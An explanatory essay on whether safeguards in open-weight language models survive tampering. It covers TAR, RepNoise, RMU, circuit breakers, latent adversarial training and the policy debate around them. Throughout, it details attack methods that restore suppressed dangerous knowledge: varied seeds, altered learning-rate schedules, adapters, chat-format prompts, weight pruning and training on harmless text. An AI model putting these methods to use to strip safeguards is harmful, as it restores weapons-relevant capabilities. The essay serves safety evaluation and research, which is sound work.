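In July 2024, just before the TAR paper came out, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidelines for AI developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In an appendix table of example safeguards, NIST recommends training methods that "make it more difficult for subsequent fine-tuning to remove safeguards". It cites only Henderson and colleagues' paper on self-destructing models for this, so the recommendation rested on a single small experiment. NIST also suggests filtering the training data and, if no practical safeguard is sufficient, changing the development plan or not developing the model.

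NIST wanted "reliable evidence" that a safeguard was effective before anyone relied on it to prevent serious misuse, and it wanted developers to release weights only when the risk of misuse was adequately controlled. It also suggested a margin of safety, since attackers keep learning how to get around safeguards after a release. This standard was demanding because, as NIST acknowledged, there were no effective techniques for judging whether safeguards were adequate under real-world conditions.

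A second agency in the US Department of Commerce, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), considered whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), also came out in July and recommended monitoring such models without restricting them. NTIA said that weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before releasing the weights "may work". But it added that experts had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work, and that the protections available to closed models might turn out to be significantly stronger.

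NTIA warned that adversaries can fine-tune existing safeguards away and then distribute the altered model freely, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques" (quoted in DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses 'open' AI models*). Free distribution is also a problem for Mazeika's aim, because if a safeguard deters 99 adversaries out of 100, the remaining one can remove it and give the altered model to the others.

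In California, lawmakers were debating what developers should be responsible for. Senate Bill 1047 would have required safety measures and testing for models that cost more than $100 million to develop. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* disclosed, the center's Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, so closely linked organisations were promoting both the law and the research on durable safeguards. Nathan Calvin, a policy counsel at the Action Fund, summarised the amendments of 15 August. Three of them affect open-weight models, according to Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*:

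- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, where the earlier text had required "reasonable assurance". Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law: what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would not count as a developer and would have no obligations under the bill.
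- If someone modified a model and caused harm with it, the original developer would be liable only if the model had "materially enabled" that harm. A developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

As Calvin describes them, the amendments set no technical standard for safeguards. They would have left the original developer with the duty of care in most cases of tampering, since removing a safeguard would usually cost far less than $10 million. The liability rule resembles an assumption in TAR's threat model, which excludes attackers with enough computing power to train their own model. California's legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

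Tamirisa and colleagues had already based an argument on the same legal standard, which requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. They argued that if malicious users can easily adapt a model to cause critical harm, its developer may have unknowingly failed in that duty and could be liable under existing law. They concluded that developers urgently needed safeguards that withstand tampering, which would also be a valuable tool for regulators. They described this research as crucial if open-weight releases were to continue in line with regulation.

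The argument gives developers a motive to want durable safeguards, but it is not evidence that such safeguards are possible. A developer without a working safeguard can also take care by keeping the weights private. If effective safeguards became available at a reasonable cost, a developer who released a model without them would probably find it harder to show reasonable care. The legal value of a method like TAR therefore depends on whether it works against the people a court would expect a developer to foresee.

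### Doubts at the time

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that supports open AI development, objected to parts of NIST's draft in comments submitted in September 2024. It pointed out that several of the risks in the draft had no broadly established safety protocols, asked for more research, and said NIST should not expect developers to apply protocols "that do not yet exist". The group expressed doubt about the state of the science in 2024, but did not predict that research would fail.

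*Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, an undated position paper that its writers say they wrote in a single day, argues that research on tamper resistance offers "promising solutions" for making tampering harder. It cites TAR as a method that keeps refusal scores high after an attack, but refusals were where TAR did worst. One commenter on the paper worried that the word "promising" would make policymakers too optimistic, because nobody yet knew whether anyone could build robust safeguards in time for much more powerful AI. The writers agreed that they should have made this clearer.

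Another commenter found the idea implausible for open-weight AI agents that can act on their own. The commenter could not see how the developer's rules would survive when the owner could change the agent's weights and the software around it, and the agent could look up dangerous subjects on the internet.

The most detailed doubts came in December 2024, when Qi and colleagues warned against relying too heavily on current durable safeguards. They had found that the safeguards were extremely difficult to evaluate, and that evaluations could easily make them look more durable than they were. Henderson, who had spoken well of TAR in August, was a co-author. A month later, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of its guidelines, described safeguards against misuse as "often brittle". NIST's example was a model that complies with a harmful request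 after a user rewords it, which requires no fine-tuning.

### Six propositions and their tests

None of these people or agencies gave a probability, so their accuracy can't be scored numerically. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Most of the statements also lack a deadline. They can still be restated as claims that evidence could support or contradict, although some of these claims are stricter than the original statements. For example, Hendrycks expressed a hope, so he would not have made a false prediction if research stalled.

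1. Safeguards can withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps. This was the main claim in the 2024 TAR abstract. Taken literally, the team's own adapter attacks already contradicted it, so a fairer test uses only attacks that update all the weights. Independent testers should run attacks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, with data and settings that the defenders did not choose. The proposition fails if any of these attacks recovers more than half of the lost knowledge and leaves the model's general ability intact. For TAR's biology safeguard, that means a WMDP score above about 48%. An average over many attacks will not do, because the claim was that adversaries could not remove the safeguard.

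2. Later work can easily fix the known weaknesses. For TAR, these were adapters and unfamiliar learning rates. A fix counts if the patched model resists new attacks of the same type, including attacks that its developers did not simulate, and loses little more of its general ability. If every patch stops one attack and testers soon find another that works, the proposition is wrong, even if each individual patch was easy to make.

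3. Durable safeguards can make tampering expensive enough to deter most adversaries. Nobody can count the people who considered an attack and gave up, so the best available evidence is the cost of the cheapest attack that works. That cost has to be high compared with what likely attackers can spend, and also compared with the cost of getting similar help from another model that has no such safeguard. Even a high cost deters people only until somebody publishes an altered copy, so the test should include whether such copies are available to download.

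4. Further research will make safeguards steadily more robust. Tamirisa and colleagues suggested measuring progress by the number and strength of the attacks that a method can withstand. For a fair comparison over time, independent testers need to run the same attacks on old and new methods, because researchers who choose their own attacks can report ever higher step counts without any real improvement. The proposition holds if newer methods do clearly better in such tests, and fails if only their developers' own figures rise.

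5. The training data is a better place to intervene than the finished model. To test Biderman's view, researchers can train one model on filtered data and an otherwise identical one on unfiltered data, add a safeguard such as TAR or unlearning to the second, and attack both in the same way. Filtering wins if restoring the dangerous knowledge takes more data or computing power, at no greater cost to general ability. EleutherAI later worked on filtering with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, and the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* announced the results as a major advance. A complete test would also give the models access to documents or the internet. As one commenter on *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* objected, a model might learn harmful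 information after release, or work it out from harmless knowledge. In that case, a safeguard that makes the model refuse would still be necessary.

6. Developers and regulators can rely on these safeguards. NIST's first draft supplies most of a test. Before anyone concludes that attackers are unlikely to misuse a model, outside experts with adequate resources and no stake in the result should try to do so and fail. For an open-weight model, they need the weights and at least as much information as an attacker would have. They should also state how long their finding is meant to hold, since attackers will learn from anything published in the meantime. The proposition holds if a safeguard passes such a test and a developer or regulator can then justify a release that would otherwise have been too dangerous. It fails if developers add durable safeguards but still have to decide about each release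 as though an attacker could remove them.

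## December 2024: the same defences tested again

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published new attacks on the TAR and RepNoise models. Their work independently tested the claim, made four months earlier, that TAR could withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps. One of the group, Nicholas Carlini of Google, had already broken several published defences for other kinds of machine learning. Another, Peter Henderson of Princeton, had praised TAR to Knight in August.

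The group chose these two defences because their developers had said which attackers they meant to stop and when they expected the defences to fail. The group downloaded the two teams' released models and ran the teams' own attack programs before trying anything new. They checked with both teams that they had reproduced the methods correctly. All their attacks used fine-tuning, the only kind of tampering either defence was meant to resist. For TAR they tested only the biology safeguard, because the original paper had reported little benefit for refusals. Each attack on TAR lasted 1,000 steps, the low end of the range in TAR's original threat model.

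### Five runs instead of one

Fine-tuning usually begins by shuffling the training examples into an order determined by a random seed. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a different order leads to a different final model. Defenders cannot control which seed an attacker uses.

The attack program that came with RepNoise did not shuffle the examples, and it always took the model's most probable next token when generating answers, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran the program unchanged and got the published scores. They then turned on shuffling, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. At the two higher of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the same attack made the undefended Llama model. The published scores were within the range of the five runs, so they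 were accurate, but they came from a single, fairly lucky order of the data.

TAR had the same weakness. The group repeated three attacks from the original paper, all of which update every weight. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP biology score to about 45%. With five seeds for each attack, the best run exceeded 60% for all three. The undefended model scored 71.1% in the new tests, so a score of 60% means

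share recovered = (60 − 25) ÷ (71.1 − 25) = 35 ÷ 46.1 ≈ 0.76

The attacks restored at least three quarters of the lost knowledge. Before the attacks, the TAR model scored 28.1%, which corresponds to 7% of that knowledge.

A defence that usually works may still give little protection against someone who can try again. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

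1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one run in five succeeds, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes ten has an 89% chance. The attacker can test each altered model and keep the best. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators repeat every attack with different seeds and report the worst result for the defence.

Tamirisa and colleagues had meant to shuffle the data in their tests of TAR, but they later found that a widely used software library had been replacing their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, their test attacks presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training. When they corrected the fault, they too found that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack varied with the order of the data.

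### Standard software and a different schedule

Both teams had written their own fine-tuning programs. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a standard open-source program that a large community had been improving for years, keeping the models, data and main settings the same. The attacks on RepNoise now succeeded consistently, and the defended model ended up as harmful as the undefended one.

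A fault in the program originally used to attack RepNoise may explain part of the difference. Fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers should teach a model to produce the answers, but this program also trained the model to predict the questions and the padding (meaningless tokens that bring short examples up to a common length). This wasted some of the training, so RepNoise had faced a weaker attack than an ordinary user would launch with standard software.

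The group also found that about 75% of the questions Rosati and colleagues used to measure harmfulness appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. The group built new sets from BeaverTails with no overlap, containing 4,986 examples for the attack and 699 questions for the test. After fine-tuning with the standard program, the RepNoise model and the undefended model did not differ significantly. This undercuts the RepNoise paper's most encouraging finding, that the defence carried over to new examples from the same dataset.

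The standard program made the attacks on TAR more successful and less variable. The group then changed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how far the weights move at different stages of a run. One of the original attacks had given very different results from run to run and sometimes failed. With a slightly different schedule, it recovered most of the biology score every time without more computation. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried several schedules, but not this one.

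The group also repeated one of the two adapter attacks in the TAR paper and confirmed the TAR team's own finding that it largely removed the safeguard. Qi and colleagues objected that the TAR paper's security claims gave too little weight to this failure, since adapters are an ordinary tool that any attacker might use.

### Hidden or removed?

To find out why some attacks on TAR failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss at every step. In the failed attacks, the loss rose sharply within the first few steps, and the gradients were extremely large at the same point. A larger gradient usually means a longer step, but a gradient is only accurate close to the current weights, so a very long step can damage abilities unrelated to the attack. The group suspects that this happened, and that the attacker spent the remaining steps training a broken model. In the attack with the new schedule,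 the early spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the biology score recovered.

This explanation would also account for the low general knowledge that Tamirisa and colleagues found after failed attacks. They interpret the failures more favourably, taking the attacked model's high entropy as clear evidence that the training objective was working as intended. The two accounts are compatible, because any starting weights from which the simulated attacks end in high entropy satisfy TAR's objective. Weights that contain no dangerous knowledge would meet that condition, but so would weights that still contain it and make the first few steps of fine-tuning go wrong, and the objective does not favour removing the knowledge.

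To tell these possibilities apart, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on its retain set, which is text that the defence was never meant to make it forget and that did not contain the missing knowledge. If a model has lost its knowledge of a subject, training it on other subjects should not bring that knowledge back. But most of the biology score returned, both with TAR's own program and with the standard one. The chemistry and cybersecurity scores could also recover, depending on the settings and the seed.

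The evidence would be stronger if the group had also given the same training to a model that had never learned the biology, to check that its score stayed near 25%. Still, it's hard to see how 1,000 steps on text about other subjects could teach a model to answer expert biology questions, so the knowledge was probably in the weights all along.

RepNoise failed a similar test. The group fine-tuned the model on two sets of 100 harmless exchanges, and it largely regained its willingness to answer harmful questions on three tests. Rosati and colleagues had described RepNoise as removing information about harmful text, although their own classifier results had already cast doubt on that. Other researchers were finding at the time that ordinary unlearning methods similarly hid knowledge rather than removing it.

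The group compares this to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. An attacker usually finds the right alteration by following the gradient of the model's error. Some defences made this gradient useless, for example by making it erratic, so the usual attacks failed. But the model still made the same mistakes, and an attacker who found a way around the bad gradient could exploit them. Qi and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on this problem, *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*, which Carlini co-wrote. TAR seems to have had a similar effect on the gradient that an attacker uses to change the weights.

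According to Qi and colleagues, even after a decade of research on adversarial examples, defences that appear at leading conferences still regularly fail when somebody adapts the attack slightly or corrects a detail in the code. They hope that research on durable safeguards will avoid this problem, and recommend adaptive attacks, which testers design around how a particular defence works. Their own changed schedule was one such attack, because they designed it after seeing the early spike in the loss.

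### The same questions in another format

The first TAR model to be released had a more basic problem. Its dangerous knowledge was accessible without any fine-tuning.

Researchers usually score WMDP by checking which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. The first TAR model scored 24.0% by this method, just below chance. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama-3's standard chat format, in which the model normally receives users' messages. The model now tended to reply in ordinary sentences, so comparing the four letters was no longer a fair way to score it. Instead, they had GPT-4o read each reply and record which option the model had chosen, and had people do the same as a check. The score was above 45% by both methods.

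Both changes mattered. When the group used the chat format but still compared the letters, the TAR model scored only 30.0%. The undefended model fell from 71.1% to 56.5% under the same conditions, even though its knowledge was intact, so this way of marking suits the chat format poorly. But a trivial change to the start of the prompt raised the first TAR model's score to 39.8% with the marking unchanged. A score of 45%, reached without altering the weights, is a recovered share of about 43% on the usual scale.

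The TAR team found the cause in their training data. On 14 October, they announced in the notes to their published code, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), that their retain set was contaminated. One of its datasets, a collection of general instructions and answers, included a lot of biology. The defence had therefore been training the model to lose this knowledge and to keep it at the same time. The team removed the biology, trained a second model with the same method and settings, and asked people to use that one for evaluations.

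By then Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first model. They repeated their work on the second model, and the results above for seeds, software and schedules all come from those tests. The second model no longer had the problem with formats, scoring between 24.3% and 28.1% across four format combinations.

The first model's low score still shows a limit of the WMDP test. A model can fail to pick the right letter and yet give the right answer in a sentence. Qi and colleagues suggest trying a few reasonable variations of the prompt before concluding that a model has lost its knowledge, though they admit that nobody can try them all.

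### Damage to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the cost of TAR's biology safeguard mainly with MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qi and colleagues got much the same result as they did on MMLU, but they also gave the models other tests, most of which require written answers:

| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
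| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| Harmful answers (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The second TAR model lost nearly all of its ability at school mathematics because it often wrote nonsense. When asked how much a woman earns from selling her ducks' eggs, it produced a string of word fragments, punctuation and pieces of computer code. MMLU does not detect this kind of failure, because a model can score well by giving the right letter a slightly higher probability than the others, without writing a sentence. TAR's scores in the table are also on the high side, because the group tried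 two prompt formats on each model and used the better result for each test. In the worse format, the second model solved 0.1% of the school mathematics problems and none of the programming tasks.

The last two rows show tests of refusal, so higher numbers are worse. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 fine-tuning study, and the second TAR model answered more than four times as many of them harmfully as the undefended model did. Qi and colleagues suggest that training for the biology safeguard may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training. A developer who added TAR to keep people from learning about pathogens could therefore make the model more likely to help with other kinds of harm.

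The safeguard also affected harmless biology. The group had GPT-4o write 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none of them would be useful for making weapons. They measured how fluent the answers were with GPT-2, an older language model. If GPT-2 gives each token of an answer a probability p, the answer's perplexity is

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

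A perplexity of 4 means that GPT-2 predicted the next token about as well, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones. Garbled text has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict. The average perplexity of the answers was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. In other formats, the second model's average was as high as 91.6. When asked to define enzymes, it produced fragments in several languages and a repeated number.

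The second TAR model was therefore better than the first at withholding dangerous biology but much worse at explaining ordinary biology. The contaminated data was probably why the first model could still discuss biology at all. Tamirisa and colleagues had shown that people could still fine-tune TAR models on economics, but the second model would have been of little use to a biology teacher or medical student.

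### What the average concealed

In the 2024 version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues summarised TAR's resistance as its average score over 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of these were variations of one attack on the same biology dataset, while only two were the adapter attacks that defeated TAR. Those two had a weight of one fourteenth in the average. Testers could have reduced that weight further by adding more variations that failed, without making the model any harder to attack.

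Qi and colleagues accept that average performance may be worth knowing, but say the sample must then account for many of the attacks being nearly identical. They say security evaluations should emphasise the worst result, which for TAR came from the adapter attacks. *TamperBench* and other common tests have since adopted this principle.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when testers average over seeds. In their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues ran every attack with three seeds and reported the mean. If two runs ended at 28% and the third at 62%, the published figure would be 39%, and readers would not learn that one attempt had succeeded. The repeats make the averages more reliable, but readers would need the highest score to learn what an attacker could achieve.

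### The TAR team's corrections

Tamirisa and colleagues discussed the criticism with Qi's group before either paper reached its final form, and each group thanks members of the other. The fourth version of the TAR paper, posted on 10 February 2025, confirms Qi's group's main findings about the method. An appendix describes the contaminated data and the fault in the shuffling. Tamirisa's team retrained their models, reran the attacks and reduced the claim in the abstract from "thousands" of fine-tuning steps to "hundreds". They also reduced the example budget for an attacker in the threat model, which was 1,000 to 5,000 steps in the first version, to 500.

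Tamirisa and colleagues cite repeated runs with different data orders as evidence for their smaller, revised claim. In these runs, the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps, and they report the same for nearly all their other attacks. The attacks by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, so they do not directly contradict the revised claim.

The difference between the two budgets is small for an attacker, however, because an attack that has not worked after 500 steps can run for another 500, which only doubles the compute. The revised claim also depends on the type of attack. TAR still failed against adapters within the new budget, and the tests do not show how it would perform over 500 steps against Qi and colleagues' schedule.

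The team also answered that developers can patch TAR, as the team had done against the two-phase attack, and the revised paper keeps the forecast that further fixes could be easy. A developer could presumably add adapters and the new schedule to the simulated attacks. But if TAR works by making fine-tuning unstable, a patch might only create a new instability that stops that particular attack. The model could then score low after the attack whether the patch had removed the knowledge or hidden it differently. Fine-tuning the patched model on unrelated data would be a better test.

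The revised paper still calls the problem tractable. The new tests don't rule that out, since TAR resisted many attacks that removed ordinary unlearning in a few steps.

### What the critics conceded

Qi and colleagues did not conclude that durable safeguards were impossible. They credited both teams with an early attempt at a hard problem and thought later work might improve the methods. They also accepted that such defences "may still increase the costs to adversaries in some cases". In their own tests with the original program and settings, for example, some attacks on TAR failed in most runs, so an attacker using them would have needed several attempts.

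If each run of an attack succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so a success rate of one in five means five runs. Once the group used standard software and a suitable schedule, nearly every run succeeded, and the average fell to about one. The defences gave the most protection against people who chose poor settings and did not try again.

Qi and colleagues would also count a method as progress if it only protected safeguards from accidental damage by ordinary users, but neither defence had been shown to do this. RepNoise lost most of its effect after training on 100 harmless exchanges, although at least one of the two sets used was chosen because it was known to weaken safeguards. TAR's biology safeguard failed when the group trained the model on text that it was supposed to remember.

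## Unlearning dangerous knowledge: the claims of 2024 and what later tests recovered

A few months before Qi and colleagues, other researchers had also recovered unlearned biology knowledge by training models on other subjects. They tested RMU and other unlearning methods, none of which had TAR's protection against simulated attacks. How much their results count against the methods' developers depends on what the developers had claimed. RMU's developers said that it would not survive fine-tuning. The paper on circuit breaking made no claim about fine-tuning attacks, and the paper on latent adversarial training claimed to improve resistance to them.

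### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) comes from the paper that introduced WMDP. The first version, released in March 2024, described a related method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which Li and colleagues replaced with RMU when they revised the paper. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a forum post, the main idea of RMU is to scramble the model's representations of dangerous text and leave those of harmless text unchanged.

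Before training, the computer picks a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and keeps it for the whole run. The forget loss is

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens t of ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖²

Here h_θ(t) is the representation of token t at one chosen layer, and c is a large constant. Lowering this loss pulls the representations of all dangerous tokens towards the same distant point, c·u. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that later layers have difficulty processing such large representations. The retain loss keeps the rest of the model as it was:

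L_retain = average over retain-set tokens t of ‖h_θ(t) − h_θ₀(t)‖²

where θ₀ stands for the original weights. RMU minimises L_forget + α · L_retain, and it changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also prepared a retain set of general biology, but RMU worked better with unrelated articles, which were less likely to reteach the model the forgotten material.

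| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

By these scores, the models kept between 11% and 18% of their biology knowledge above the guessing level. The best of three older methods reduced Zephyr-7B's biology score only to 43.8%, and lowered its MMLU score by seven points. RMU was less precise on subjects close to the dangerous ones, and also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

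### What its developers claimed

Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models. A company would apply it before serving a model, to remove dangerous knowledge that users could otherwise get by bypassing the model's refusals. If customers fine-tuned the model through the company's service, the company would apply RMU again afterwards.

"The WMDP Benchmark" did not promise that unlearning would survive fine-tuning in open-weight models, so RMU's later failure under fine-tuning did not contradict it. The paper warned that unlearned information "can be trivially re-introduced by malicious actors", and it reported that a model treated with CUT recovered its cybersecurity score after fine-tuning. The appendix is inconsistent about the data used for that test. The main text gives it as the harmless retain set, but a caption gives it as the forget set. If it was the retain set, the recovery was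 an early sign that the model still held the knowledge.

Some of the paper's other claims were bolder. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick the right answers from the treated model's representations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU does not "merely mask or hide the information superficially", but they also wrote that RMU, which changes only three layers, perhaps obscures knowledge more than it removes it. As further evidence of resilience, they reported that GCG, a program that searches for text that makes a model comply, succeeded against the ordinary Yi-34B within 50 steps but had still failed against the treated model after 2,500. That test used one question from each of the two subjects.

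### Circuit breaking

In June 2024, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted RMU's approach to harmful answers in general. Their method is meant to interrupt a model that has started to write something harmful, whatever prompt got it that far. RMU's constant c needs a lot of tuning, so they dropped the random target and trained the model to move its representations away from the original ones:

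L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_θ(x), h_θ₀(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the new and old representations of a harmful text x point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum with 0 stops the training from pushing them any further apart. A retain loss like RMU's protects harmless text. At step t of T, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

so training begins with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both terms. A model with good refusals rarely produces the harmful answers that this training needs. The team therefore left out the requests and showed the model only the answers. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

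They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench requests, sent plainly and with nine kinds of attack. The requests' average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's conversation score hardly changed. Under attack, the model often began a harmful answer and then lapsed into meaningless text.

Zou and colleagues described the resulting models as "intrinsically safer" and said that the method removes the ability to produce harmful outputs. Two of their attacks altered the numbers inside the running model to simulate a worst-case attacker, but none of their attacks changed the weights. The paper therefore contains no evidence about fine-tuning, although readers could easily take its language to mean that the safeguard would last. In July, Schwinn made a few simple changes to one of the two internal attacks, which targeted the model's input representations, and reached a success rate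 of 100% (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024). Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% for Llama and 15.7% for a Mistral model.

### Latent adversarial training

TAR simulates changes to the weights. Latent adversarial training simulates changes to the representations, which takes far less computation because there is no need to fine-tune a copy of the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into an early part f, which turns the text x into representations, and a later part g, which turns those into an answer. A simulated attacker looks for a small disturbance δ that makes a chosen bad answer ỹ as likely as possible:

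δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises ℓ( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

The defender then trains the weights to give the good answer y in spite of the disturbance:

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ( g(f(x) + δ*), y )

The limit ε keeps the disturbance small. In earlier versions, the attack was designed only to spoil the good answer. Sheshadri and colleagues aimed it at a specific bad answer and disturbed four evenly spaced layers of the model.

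The technique is added to other methods. Combined with refusal training on Llama-3-8B, it lowered the success rate of prefilling, an attack that writes the beginning of the model's answer for it, from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% for ordinary refusal training. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.5 points. For unlearning, the team added the technique to RMU and two older methods and reported that a model then needed substantially more examples to relearn the lost material. This claim about fine-tuning is only relative, since the team did not specify how many steps or examples the safeguard should withstand.

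### Recovery from ten harmless examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (September 2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues asked whether unlearning removes knowledge at all. They used the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. For comparison, they made one version with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general unlearning method, and another with ordinary refusal training on the same dangerous subjects. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

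| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing certain directions from the representations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Improved prompt search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
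| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

Ten harmless examples brought back most of what RMU had suppressed:

share recovered = (61.6 − 25) ÷ (64.4 − 25) = 36.6 ÷ 39.4 ≈ 0.93

The figure is 81% for refusal training and 70% for NPO. General knowledge fell by less than two points, so the recovered models were still usable. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three recovered completely. By this test, RMU was easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. NPO was harder to undo, but it had already lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

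The last two rows concern claims that Li and colleagues did make. Łucki and colleagues confirmed that hardly any of the dangerous knowledge can be read from the middle layers of an RMU model, much as the linear probe had indicated. But they recovered the knowledge in other ways, so the probe could not establish what the weights contained. The claim that RMU resists GCG also failed once they adapted the GCG search to RMU. Running that search required access to the weights, which a customer of a closed model would not have.

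### Why unrelated data is evidence of hiding

As with TAR, training on text that does not contain the answers can hardly teach them to a model. The case is stronger here because the attack used only ten texts on general biology, which cannot hold the answers to 1,273 specialised questions. Most of the recovered knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights.

Two of the other attacks recovered knowledge without any training, which is evidence that it was still in the model. Deleting weights cannot add facts to a model, yet Łucki and colleagues recovered about three quarters of the apparently lost knowledge by deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights. They recovered all of it by removing directions from the model's representations, which left the weights unchanged. They used the original model to find those directions, so some information could have leaked in that way, but a few directions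 per layer could hardly encode answers to so many questions.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a study of methods derived from RMU, reported a similar result with a different kind of unrelated data. Attacks aimed at biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. The two subjects share few facts, but the same training had suppressed both.

Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues had already offered an explanation in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They fine-tuned models on artificial tasks with known rules so that they could check which abilities the models retained. The abilities usually survived behind the "wrapper" mentioned earlier and returned within a few steps of training on a task where they were useful.

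RMU fits this description well. It alters three layers so that text about a dangerous subject triggers heavy noise in the model's calculations, but it leaves the layers that store most of the knowledge unchanged. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology probably teaches the model to process biology normally again, which switches off the noise for dangerous biology too. This would also explain why so little data is enough, since the attacker has to undo one general response rather than restore facts one at a time. But Jain and colleagues worked with simple tasks, so their results alone could not show that every unlearning method leaves knowledge in place.

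### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning data that seems unrelated to the forgotten material may still teach a model some of it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on loosely related public text. Medical articles led one model to give harmful information about biological weapons, and general information about Harry Potter led another to reproduce passages from the books. For a model unlearned by gradient ascent, which makes the forget-set text less likely, the average score on dangerous questions rose from 1.27 to 6.2. The medical articles could have taught the model part of what it needed to answer those questions. That explanation is harder to apply to a second experiment, in which the team split the forgotten text into two parts, trained the model on one, and got it to produce keywords that appeared only in the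 other.

Deeb and Roger made this split the basis of a general test in October 2024. They began with a strict definition. Suppose a model has to forget whether governments founded the World Health Organization in 1948 or 1949. If the answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should come out no differently. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the original model and U(θ) is the model after unlearning. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimated it. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and had the model unlearn all of them. An attacker then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the facts, 628 questions, and took a test on the remaining 157. Whatever the attacker recovered on the test must have come from the weights.

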